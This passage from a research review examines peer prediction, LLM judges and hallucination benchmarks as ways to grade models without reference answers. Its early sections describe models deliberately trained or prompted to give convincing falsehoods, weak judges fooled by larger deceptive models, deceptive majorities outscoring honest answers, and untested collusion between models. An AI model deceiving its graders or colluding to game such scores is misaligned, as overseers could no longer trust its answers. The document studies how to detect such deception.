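The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a *prior*, meaning they agree on how likely every combination of honest answers is. Under this assumption, no participant can raise its expected score by misreporting its answer if everyone else is honest. Honest reporting by everyone is therefore a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score.

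Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic, since developers train models on different data. Their second theorem lets priors differ, provided that participants and experts come from the same varied population and that their numbers, n and m, are both at least

(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

I₀ limits how strongly one answer can bear on another, L₀ limits how far the priors can disagree, and |A| is the number of possible answers. With probability 1 − δ, nobody can then gain more than ε by being dishonest. If I₀ and L₀ are both 1, there are four possible answers, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and the same number of experts. The training experiment had four participants and one expert, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover its results.

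In these theorems, a model is honest if it reports what it believes, so a model that mistakenly believes Philadelphia is the capital is honest when it says so. Honest reporting is also not the only equilibrium with the highest score. If every model swapped "yes" and "no", and the experts knew it, each answer would carry as much information as before, so all the scores would stay the same. The theorems cover only cases where one participant deviates alone, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion between models as an open problem.

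An incentive also works only if the model is trained on the scores or tries to maximise them. The theory alone gives no reason to expect that peer prediction can grade ordinary models.

### Training and grading with a weak expert

The experiments used models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters and 37,079 questions in 85 subjects. The questions had reference answers, but Qiu and colleagues used them only to check the results.

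The training test used a copy of Llama-3.1-8B that had been damaged by training on 50,000 deceptive answers. Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, then produced answers, and a 135-million-parameter expert scored them. Training the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs restored most of its lost accuracy. Ratings from a 7-billion-parameter LLM judge worked less well. The same training hardly affected an undamaged Llama, so it does not seem to make an ordinary model more accurate.

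In another test, Qiu and colleagues prompted the same model to answer either honestly or with convincing falsehoods, and checked which scoring methods distinguished the two. LLM judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Their explanation is that an expert that can solve the problem itself gains little from the source's answer, while a weak expert depends on it, so a misleading answer harms the weak expert's predictions more and receives a lower score.

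The pattern is less regular for individual questions. The honest version outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the pairing of models. A 360-million-parameter expert did about as well with 3-billion-parameter participants as a 7-billion-parameter expert did with 1.5-billion-parameter participants, although only the first expert is weak.

Mistakes are harder to detect than deliberate lies. The table shows how the scores correlated with whether answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

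| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with labels that mark answers only as right or wrong. That can shrink a correlation, but it doesn't explain a negative one. With the 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones. They advise trying several experts on tasks that have reference answers and keeping the best, but that expert may not be the best for questions without reference answers.

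Peer-prediction scores correlated better with accuracy when averaged over whole subjects, at 0.50 overall and about 0.8 in mathematics and biology. The correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction was therefore most reliable where people can usually check answers by other means, and almost useless in the subjects that contain most of the disputed questions.

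LLM judges can grade stronger models inaccurately even when no answers are deliberately false. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, which shared some of the judge's errors, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones, which lost marks when they were right and the judge was wrong. Checking some of the answers by hand can correct for this bias, but it takes work. According to Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge no more capable than the model it grades can at best halve the number of true labels that researchers need.

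### Shared misconceptions and the lone dissenter

Suppose five models name the capital of Pennsylvania. Four answer Philadelphia and one answers Harrisburg. Before reading any answer, the expert gives each target a 60% chance of answering Philadelphia and a 40% chance of answering Harrisburg. The expert changes these to 80% and 20% after reading a source that answers Philadelphia, and to 30% and 70% after reading one that answers Harrisburg.

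| Source's answer | Score for each target saying Philadelphia | Score for the target saying Harrisburg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 (three targets) | ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69 | 0.04 |
| Harrisburg | ln(0.3/0.6) = −0.69 (four targets) | None | −0.69 |

The only correct model ranks last. It could score higher with a longer answer, such as "Harrisburg, though many people think it is Philadelphia". If that answer raised the expert's probability of Philadelphia to 80%, the correct model would average 0.29 and rank first. But the gain would come from predicting the others' mistake, and a model that could predict the mistake but not name the right capital could gain in the same way.

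Qiu and colleagues ran a related test in which two or three of the four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive answers scored higher than the honest ones. A much smaller expert still tended to favour honest answers, though its results were mixed when three participants were deceptive. Weak experts also did well in a test with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three families. These results are encouraging about lying, but they don't show whether the method works in the Philadelphia case, where the majority is honest but mistaken.

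Models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair with no publicly known connection chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

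Some of this agreement comes from a preference for famous answers. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) estimated the popularity of each option from Wikipedia and tested 22 models. On questions that included a popular wrong option as a trap, choosing more popular options was strongly correlated with lower accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.89). For example, a question about the capital of Pennsylvania might offer Philadelphia, which is far better known than the correct answer, Harrisburg. But shared facts can't explain all the agreement. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) showed models 10,000 random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed with a kappa as high as 0.35, although the questions had no correct answer.

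Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to 8.8%.

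Choosing models from different families helped only a little. In readings of the models' internal activations, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, the share rose slightly. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' text output, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Contradictions can reveal some of these errors without labels. If both models accept "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and also "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", both have accepted something false. If both accept only the false statement, this check misses the error.

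Adding more models has limited value for the same reason. Kohli had nine judges from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences for entailment and calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth. If k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors, the answer is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

An unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Kohli counted a label as an error if it differed from the one chosen by most of the 100 human annotators, and deliberately included many pairs on which those annotators disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings.

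Lone correct dissenters also occur in practice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

The *surprisingly popular* rule, which Drazen Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, is meant to find the right answer when only a minority knows it. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how others will answer, and the rule picks whichever answer gets more votes than people predicted. In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' example, respondents are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. 20% say no, but the average prediction is 8%, so the rule correctly picks "no". It works if the people who know the answer also know that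 most others don't.

Language models don't reliably fit that description. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule and four others, including a majority vote, with five open models on yes/no questions. None consistently beat asking once. On 35 very difficult questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular rule's answer was right 80% of the time. The models were much better at predicting each other's answers than at judging which answers were correct. This is also a problem for peer prediction, which rewards models for predicting each other's answers in the hope that this reflects how well they judge correctness.

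Correlations between models can still be useful if they are measured. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) estimates them from many questions without reference answers, and proves that a rule based on them has an advantage over a majority vote. Such a rule can give less weight to models whose answers merely duplicate one another. It cannot correct a mistake that all the models make.

Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of the 0.77 is due to luck, since three forecasters who all sensibly give an event a 70% chance will be off by the same amount if it doesn't happen. The human figure also comes from other research, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Even so, a high peer-prediction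 score would be weak evidence that a forecast is accurate, because models this similar would predict each other's answers well whether they were right or wrong.

Agreement may be more useful for flagging questions that need a search for evidence or a human check. *Consensus is Not Verification* suggests this use in the summary of its later version, titled *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*.

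### Creative answers

Peer prediction would reward the most conventional story. If most models respond to a request for a lighthouse story with one about a lonely old keeper, another story like that helps the expert predict them, but a story about a keeper who breeds racing pigeons doesn't, however good it is. The effect could be large. Kim, Garg and colleagues quote a finding by Wenger and Kenett that models' responses to creative tasks are much more similar to each other than people's are.

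Reversing the score would not measure creativity either. A page of random letters also fails to predict what other models will write, so a low score can't distinguish an original story from nonsense. The chemist who wants new battery materials has the same problem, because a compound that only one model suggests will score badly even if later experiments confirm it. Training on the scores would push models towards compounds they all already suggest.

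Peer prediction could still help with the factual parts of a creative text. A checker could take the description of loading a musket from a historical novel, ask several models how soldiers loaded that musket, and score the novel's version alongside their answers. This would avoid scoring the invented characters, but it would also miss any mistake about muskets that the models share.

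## Tests in invented worlds and stories

A researcher who programs a small world, such as a room with two locked doors and a red ball, can check any claim about it without searching for evidence or polling other models. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark from such worlds, so each question has a right answer before any model sees it. Novelists also decide what is true in their worlds, but they leave most of it unwritten, so stories are harder to check.

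### From a world state to a verdict

HalluWorld tests language models on chess positions, recordings of an AI agent typing commands into a Linux terminal, and grid-based game levels with keys, fires and floods. For the games and chess, a program stores the complete state of the world, such as the square each piece is on. It writes out some of that state as text, asks the model a question with a fixed answer format, and compares the reply with the stored state.

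In their earlier paper on definitions, Liu and colleagues describe a model that wrongly claims White can capture Black's queen when a pawn is in the way. A program can catch this error by describing a position and asking whether White can take the queen in one move. For example, White might have a king on g1 and a rook on d1, and Black a king on g8, a queen on d8 and a pawn on d5. A model that checks only whether the rook and queen share a column answers yes, even though the pawn blocks the rook.

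To check, the program lists White's legal moves. The rook can go up the column to d2, d3 or d4, or take the pawn on d5, but it can't jump over the pawn. No legal move ends on d8, so the claim is false. If the program deletes the pawn and repeats the question, the same answer is true. The program can produce thousands of such questions without anyone having to label them.

The program also controls what information the model gets. The board alone doesn't show whether the pawn started on d7 or reached that column by capturing, but a list of the earlier moves would.

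Liu and colleagues start from real chess puzzles and play 14 random legal moves, so that a model can't rely on memorised positions. Adding a second description of the board with two pieces swapped raised the error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 0.3% to 4.0%. Some game levels have notice boards that contradict what the model can observe, and these partly misled even strong models.

### Scores in three closed worlds

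The table gives the share of wrong answers for five of the models. Uncertainty questions, such as what is in a sealed room, test whether a model recognises the limits of its evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

| Model | Game levels | Chess | Terminal | Uncertainty, game levels | Uncertainty, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% | 0.1% | 23.1% |
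| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% | 0.3% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% | 3.4% | 39.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% | 1.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% | 0.5% | 47.1% |

Liu and colleagues use "hallucination" broadly, counting every wrong answer as one. Without reasoning, and with a limit of 256 tokens per answer, GPT-5.5 got 48.3% of the chess questions wrong. On yes/no questions about a visible board, it was wrong 47.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That looks more like a failure to work out the position than a tendency to make things up.

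The high error rates on uncertainty questions in the terminal are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 wrote those questions and their correct answers from the recorded sessions and rated whether each question was answerable, so the correct answers depend partly on its judgment, not only on how the test was constructed. In both uncertainty examples in the paper, the correct answer is that the evidence contradicts the claim, so a cautious "cannot determine" would count as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues also cut the middle out of the longest sessions, which may have removed evidence.

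Even allowing for this, a model that does well in one closed world may not do well in another. Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the best model on the game levels but far behind it in chess. Results in closed worlds are an even weaker guide to how a model will handle open questions. In a game level, a model can learn that "can't determine" is right whenever a room is out of view, but a question about the fall of the western Roman Empire has no such clear line between what the evidence settles and what it doesn't.

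Proof checkers also verify results without a reference answer. Lean, a widely used one, tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, so it can confirm a theorem that nobody has proved before. This works only because the rules completely specify what counts as a valid step. Lean can't check whether the formal statement captures what a mathematician meant in ordinary language, and a failed proof doesn't show that the statement is false.

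### What a story makes true

Conan Doyle didn't need to mention that Sherlock Holmes's home in Baker Street is nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, because a reader with a map of London can work it out. The philosopher David Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, explains such truths using *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things could have been. He considers the worlds in which someone tells the Holmes stories as known fact. A claim is true in the stories if it holds in whichever of these worlds differ least from ours. Moving Baker Street would add a needless difference, so in those worlds it is where the map shows it.

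Lewis also offers a version that replaces our world with the world as the story's original community believed it to be. The two versions can give different answers. In "The Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a viper used a rope to reach its victim, but *Truth in Fiction* (2014), a post on the curiosities website Futility Closet, relates the objection that this species can't climb ropes. Under the version based on our world, the viper reached its victim some other way and Holmes was wrong, which Lewis notes is compatible with the text. Under the other version, Holmes was right if Conan Doyle's first readers believed that vipers climb ropes.

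Some questions about a story have no answer under either version. Futility Closet's *A Glass Darkly* (2020) cites the philosopher Terence Parsons's example of whether Holmes has a mole on his back. On Lewis's account, he has one in some of the nearest worlds and not in others. The same post describes a bookseller who offers three titles and refers to them as five volumes. Either two of the titles have two volumes each, or one has three. Every nearest world contains one of these arrangements, so it is true in the story that one or the other is right, but neither is true in the story on its own.

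This is different from an unverifiable claim about the real world. A small-town library opened in a particular year even if nobody recorded it, but there is no such unrecorded fact about Holmes's back.

Stories that contradict themselves need separate treatment, because no possible world fits them. Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, suggests dividing such a fiction into consistent parts and counting a claim as true if it is true in at least one of them. It is then true that Watson was wounded in the shoulder and true that he was wounded in the leg, but not true that he was wounded in both. A checker that looks up one claim at a time would accept both locations, so it has to compare claims to find the contradiction.

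A sentence in the text can also be false in the story. Lewis discusses a song narrated by a stockman called Ugly Dave, who boasts that he is the best at everything. The singer is pretending to be a liar, so the boasts are false in the world of the song.

### One story under two standards

Here is a complete story, invented for the purpose:

> The sea reached Dodge City, Kansas, the year Ada was born. She kept its lighthouse for forty years, blind since childhood, and knew every ship by its bell. One night a ship came in without a bell. Ada read the name on its bow and went down to meet it.

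| Claim | In the real world | In the story |
|---|---|---|
| Dodge City is on the coast | False | True |
| Dodge City is more than 500 miles from the sea | True | False |
| Dodge City is in North America | True | True, though the text doesn't mention it |
| The ship without a bell carried grain | No such ship | Undetermined |
| Ada could see the name on the bow | No such person | In conflict with her blindness |

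A checker with an atlas would wrongly accept a sequel in which Ada drives 500 miles to the nearest sea. The last row of the table may be a plot hole or a clue that Ada has been pretending to be blind, and a reader can't tell which from these four sentences.

### Finding plot holes

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, use Lewis's theory to define a *continuity error*. If F is the set of statements that make up a story f, a statement φ is an error when the others make its negation true:

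isTrue(f, F without φ) ⟹ isTrue(f, not φ)

A fuller version also lets the reader use background knowledge, such as that blind people can't read painted names.

Ahuja and colleagues planted errors in known places by having language models pick a fact from the first act of an old story and rewrite the story as if that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. Ada, for example, might be blind in the opening but able to see at the end. At least three people checked each result, and about 70% of roughly 300 edited stories passed. The benchmark contains 207 of the stories that passed and 207 unedited originals.

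Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, classified 76% of the stories correctly. Nine English undergraduates also scored 76% on a sample of 50 stories. Guessing would score 50%. On 200 longer stories, averaging about 2,700 words, the best model scored 61%. An entailment model that compared every pair of sentences scored 53% on the short stories, partly because sentences that conflict in isolation can be consistent in context.

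These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The older models mistook magic in fairy tales for a logical error and a character's bluff for a contradiction. People rarely made these mistakes, and mostly erred by overlooking details.

Ahuja and colleagues then ran their best detector on original fairy tales and on summaries of them written by language models. It flagged 31% of the originals and at least 45% of each model's summaries. In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep and he chases the prince. A summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku left out the waking, so the dragon chased the prince while still asleep. Each event in that sequence is faithful to the source, but the summary contradicts itself. The 31% rate for the originals is a reason for caution, because those flags must be false alarms, unlabelled plot holes already in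 the tales, or both.

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in much longer stories. They gave models 2,000 prompts, each asking for 8,000 to 10,000 words, and had o4-mini search the stories for 19 kinds of error and quote the conflicting passages. GPT-5 with reasoning averaged 0.113 errors per 10,000 words, or about one error in every eleven stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.520 errors per 10,000 words.

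The true rates are probably higher. The older o3-mini did little better than chance on Ahuja and colleagues' longer stories, and GPT-5's stories were more than three times as long. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) reports that when a judge reads an entire story of 50,000 or 100,000 words, the number of contradictions it finds grows far more slowly than the story's length. To address this, the paper puts a marker in the text and has the judge report only contradictions whose later part comes after the marker.

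Improving the judge would still not settle which contradictions are faults. Li, Guo and colleagues give the example of a lady in Victorian London who takes out an iPhone and posts on Instagram. This is a mistake in a realistic novel, but it may be the joke in a comedy about time travel. Lewis thinks the hardest contradictory stories are meant to defy any attempt to work out what is true in them. Less extreme stories can also depend on contradictions, as when a twist reveals that the narrator lied in chapter one. Training a model to minimise the number of contradictions could therefore make its plots safer and duller.

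### Characters who know too much

Researchers use the term *character hallucination* when a model has a character say something the character couldn't know, even if it is true in the story. For example, a detective might correctly name the murderer before anyone has found the body.

*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee et al., 2024) contains 10,895 interview questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, including *Harry Potter* and *The Lord of the Rings*. The model plays each character at a particular moment in the plot, so Harry in his first year at school shouldn't know whom he will marry. On a sample of 600 questions, 90% of GPT-4o's answers about events the character had witnessed were consistent with what the character knew. For future events, only 46% were, although the prompt included an instruction not to mention the future.

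Ahn and colleagues then added a step in which the model first worked out when the event happened and whether the character was there, then received a hint based on its answer. The score on future events rose to about 95%, so GPT-4o could usually tell when the events happened but hadn't used that knowledge while playing the character. The score on witnessed events fell to 83%, because the model sometimes made mistakes in the extra step.

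*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in newer models. When GPT-5.5 was playing a character and was asked whether it knew of something outside the character's world, it correctly answered no 86.9% of the time. On multiple-choice questions about such things, it chose the option to decline only 45.2% of the time. The format may have contributed, since multiple-choice questions resemble exams, which models have had a lot of practice answering. *Staying In Character* (2026) also uses multiple choice. In 1,944 of its 4,386 questions about eight novels, the right response is to refuse, and a model that gives the true answer fails.

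In free conversation, a model might mention a fact hidden from its character by lucky guess. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) corrects for this with pairs of scenes. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror in a warehouse near a character who doesn't know the language, and a companion asks the character what they said. The twin scene has a different object and place. The score is the share of replies that mention the scene's own hidden fact minus the share that mention the twin's. If 75% of replies mention the right fact and 5% mention the twin's, the score is 70 points. A model that only guesses should average zero.

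Eleven open models averaged 67 points on the test with speech in a foreign language and 72 on the test with speech out of earshot, though most could correctly state what the character had perceived. Five of six proprietary models scored 9 or less, and GPT-6 Sol never exceeded 1. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 26 on the language test, then 3 when Zhang raised its reasoning effort.

Good scores can depend on how the scene data is arranged. Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only that arrangement, so a model that passes in one game may give away secrets in another. Giving the model only what the character can perceive stopped the leak. A game can do this automatically if it records who heard what, but for a novel someone first has to work out from the text what each character knows.

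## Experiments on hallucination and creativity

Experiments can test whether making a model's biographies more accurate also makes its stories duller. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that some loss of creativity is unavoidable, because the mechanisms behind original writing also produce plausible falsehoods. Even if this is right, the falsehoods may not be useful, and only a test on an actual task can show whether they help anyone.

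### Temperature and layers

The usual way to make a model's answers more varied is to raise its *temperature*, a setting that makes less likely words more likely to be chosen. In *Shakespearean Sparks*, He, Zhang and Cheng (2025) measured how this affects both variety and error. They chose 856 quiz and search questions with at least three accepted answers each and sampled 50 responses at a time. Their hallucination score is the share of responses that are wrong, and their creativity score is the number of different meanings among the correct ones. If 40 of the 50 responses are correct and have three different meanings among them, the hallucination score is 0.2 and the creativity score is 3.

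In four Llama models, He and colleagues also measured creativity and hallucination scores at different layers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output determines the next word. They used a technique called early exit to get answers from earlier layers too. When they raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 in Llama 3 8B, both scores went up. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored highest on both, though the four models came from three generations of Llama and so differed in more than size.

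To find the layer with the best balance, they rescaled creativity to run from 0 to 1 and calculated

balance = 0.5 × creativity + 0.5 × (1 − hallucination)

In Llama 2 7B, layer 8 of 32 did well at both temperatures and on both sets of questions. The last layer was often not the best. This comparison uses equal weights, so a user who cares mostly about accuracy might prefer a different layer.

This creativity score has little to do with originality. The accepted answers in TriviaQA, one of the two question sets, are mostly alternative names for the same thing, so "Kiel Canal" and "Nord-Ostsee-Kanal" could count as two meanings. He and colleagues also accept any response that contains a correct answer, even if the rest is false. "The Kiel Canal, dug by Napoleon's army" would pass, and the false detail might raise the creativity score by making the response different from the others. They acknowledge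 that their definition is narrow and leaves out novelty in open-ended work. Their experiments show that raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, spreads out both right and wrong answers. They don't show that the wrong answers make the right ones more varied.

Temperature may also matter less for stories. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that changing the sampling settings could make stories more varied, but had little effect on models trained on people's preferences between answers. It also found that larger models produced less varied stories, the opposite of He and colleagues' result for quiz answers.

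### Three methods for reducing hallucination

*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya et al., 2025) tested three methods for reducing hallucination. In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) compares the last layer's scores for each possible next word with an earlier layer's, and favours words whose scores rose between the two layers. Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt.

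Banerjee and colleagues applied these methods to five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 199 programming problems, and to three of the models on story-writing tasks. Some of the programming prompts banned up to five techniques, and the story prompts contained 7 to 39 requirements. They scored *divergent creativity* (producing varied and unusual ideas) separately from *convergent creativity* (meeting the task's requirements). The table shows how each method changed divergent creativity compared with the same model without it.

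| Method | Programming problems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | −3% to +12.5% | about +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | about −2.5% to +3% | about −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | about −5% to +3% | Not tested |

The 12.5% gain was the peak for the smallest model. It was a relative gain, so it would raise a score of 0.20 to 0.225. On the programming problems, Chain of Verification improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama and a Qwen coding model by only 2–4%, while Mistral 7B improved in some cases and declined in others. DoLa mostly lowered scores slightly on those problems, with one gain of 3%. None of the methods changed convergent creativity much.

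Banerjee and colleagues did not measure hallucination but relied on earlier evidence, mostly on factual questions, that the three methods make models more accurate. Their results therefore show that a method designed to reduce hallucination can make programs and stories more varied, but not that any model became both more accurate and more creative.

It is also unclear why Chain of Verification helped. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that questioning a draft leads the model to consider alternatives, but the method also gives the model several extra rounds of writing. Revising without any checking might have worked just as well, but they did not test this. Retrieval was unlikely to make a difference, because the programming problems were written as brief stories and the documents were mostly tutorials and technical manuals.

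In a follow-up, they trained probes to predict from each layer's activations whether a solution would be creative. Early layers predicted this best, which might explain why DoLa reduces creativity, since it subtracts an early layer's scores. When they strengthened the five layers most associated with creativity and weakened the five least associated, divergent creativity rose without a loss of convergent creativity. They measured the gain on programming problems against DoLa's results, so some of it may only reverse the loss of creativity DoLa caused. Probes trained on one model's solutions failed on another model.

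### Removing components and steering activations

In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) directly changed the internal processing of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The layers of these models contain *attention heads*, which pass information between words, and larger *MLP blocks*, which process the information at each word. The researchers treated each head and each quarter of an MLP block as a separate component.

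Glazer and colleagues first used *mean ablation*, which replaces a component's output with its average over many texts. The component still contributes a typical signal, but one that no longer depends on what the model is reading or writing. They ablated one component at a time, measured how far the creativity of the model's stories fell, and selected the ten components in each model with the largest combined effect on two story tests. They then ablated these components while the model answered 2,000 questions from each of two factual tests. Several of the ablations made the answers more accurate.

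To check that the accuracy gains weren't a general effect of ablation, they also ablated 200 randomly chosen components. They published accuracy results only for those top-ten components whose gains were well above the random ones. An appendix gives examples from four components in Llama and five in Qwen, so perhaps half of the ten passed in each model. That many are unlikely to have passed by luck, since if each of ten components had a 5% chance of looking exceptional, the probability that four or more would do so is about 0.1%. But readers cannot tell whether removing the remaining components made answers less accurate. If it did, the average effect of removing a creativity-linked component might be small.

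The random components may also be a poor comparison. All nine components in the appendix come from layers 10 to 17, near the middle of the models, and the paper doesn't report whether the random ones did. Four of Qwen's five are quarters of MLP blocks, which make up only about one in eight of its components. These quarters are much larger than attention heads, so ablating one may have a bigger effect on any test. A fairer control would ablate random components of the same kind from the same layers.

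Their second intervention was *activation steering*. Glazer and colleagues had each model write stories from 50 sets of three words, once with a prompt that asked for an unconventional story and once with a plain prompt. For the words "petrol", "diesel" and "pump", the creative prompt ruled out a story about filling up at a petrol station. They averaged the activations for each kind of story and subtracted the plain average from the creative one, which gave a direction, v. While the model wrote, they changed its activations, h, at every word:

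h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards the creative stories, and a negative α pushes it away from them. The table shows the share of trivia questions the model answered correctly and a story score called surprise, which measures how much the meaning changes from one sentence to the next.

| α | Llama, trivia accuracy | Llama, surprise | Qwen, trivia accuracy | Qwen, surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
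| −2 | 54.2% | 0.039 | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| −1 | 51.1% | 0.047 | 49.5% | 0.072 |
| 0 | 50.2% | 0.051 | 45.0% | 0.079 |
| +1 | 46.2% | 0.053 | 37.5% | 0.078 |
| +2 | 44.0% | 0.057 | 33.8% | 0.083 |

The results overall fit a trade-off between surprise and accuracy, but the pattern is uneven. At α = +1.5, both models' surprise scores were slightly lower than with no steering. Steering Qwen from 0 to +2 mostly reduced its accuracy, which fell by 11 points, while its surprise score rose by only 5%.

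Glazer and colleagues also calculated a hallucination direction, by subtracting the average activations for correct trivia answers from those for wrong ones. They compared it with the creativity direction using *cosine similarity*:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama, or angles of about 42 and 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always have a similarity close to 0, so the two directions clearly have something in common.

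A control direction calculated from positive and negative film reviews had a similarity to the creativity direction of −0.07 in Llama but −0.46 in Qwen. A supposedly unrelated direction can therefore have a fairly strong negative similarity to the creativity direction, so a similarity of 0.74 is less remarkable in Qwen than it would be if the control had been near zero.

Unconventional stories and wrong trivia answers could both involve less predictable words. The two directions might partly measure this, so what they have in common may not be a tendency to invent things. If so, steering towards creativity would have an effect similar to raising the temperature. Glazer and colleagues' experiments don't rule this out.

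### How general the trade-off is

Glazer and colleagues call the trade-off "structural", meaning that it comes from how current models work rather than how people prompt them. Their evidence is stronger than a correlation, because changing one thing inside the model changed both scores. But they tested only two interventions, and both started from parts of the model that they had selected for creativity. A different intervention might reduce hallucination without reducing creativity.

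Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *HARPO*, report a method that improved both scores. They trained a grader to mark passages that a source text does not support and to compare the quality of creative writing. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward that depended on whether the grader marked anything:

- if it marked nothing, reward = 1 + writing score
- if it marked something, reward = −(length of marked text ÷ length of response)

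The model got no credit for good writing if the grader found a hallucination. The training data shifted gradually from mostly creative tasks to mostly tasks based on source texts. The hallucination rate on questions about supplied documents fell from 3.29% to 1.02%, while the score on a creative-writing test rose from 17.0% to 27.5%.

The same grader supplied the reward and measured the final hallucination rate, so the model may have learned to avoid whatever the grader detects. On a separate test with human labels, the grader missed 28% of the responses that contained hallucinations. Yu and colleagues also ran each experiment only once. They measured faithfulness to a source, whereas Glazer and colleagues measured trivia accuracy, and a model could improve at one without improving at the other.

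Yu and colleagues found some trade-offs between their own training methods. Simply adding the two rewards produced a higher creative-writing score and slightly fewer hallucinations in answers to questions, but more hallucinations in summaries. A model that is mediocre at two things can often improve at both before it has to trade one for the other. Their results are therefore evidence against the claim that reducing hallucination always reduces creativity, but they don't show whether a model already very good at both would face that trade-off.

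### What the scores measure

The evidence on both sides depends on automatic scores, and several of these would be high for nonsense. The surprise score is high when neighbouring sentences have little to do with each other, whether the story has a clever twist or has become incoherent. Glazer and colleagues cite evidence that this score correlates well with experts' judgements. They also found that ablation did not make the stories much less predictable to another language model, which counts against a general collapse in quality, but they don't report the same check for steering.

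Banerjee and colleagues scored stories by how rarely they repeat a sequence of two, three or four words:

diversity = (unique pairs ÷ all pairs) × (unique triples ÷ all triples) × (unique quadruples ÷ all quadruples)

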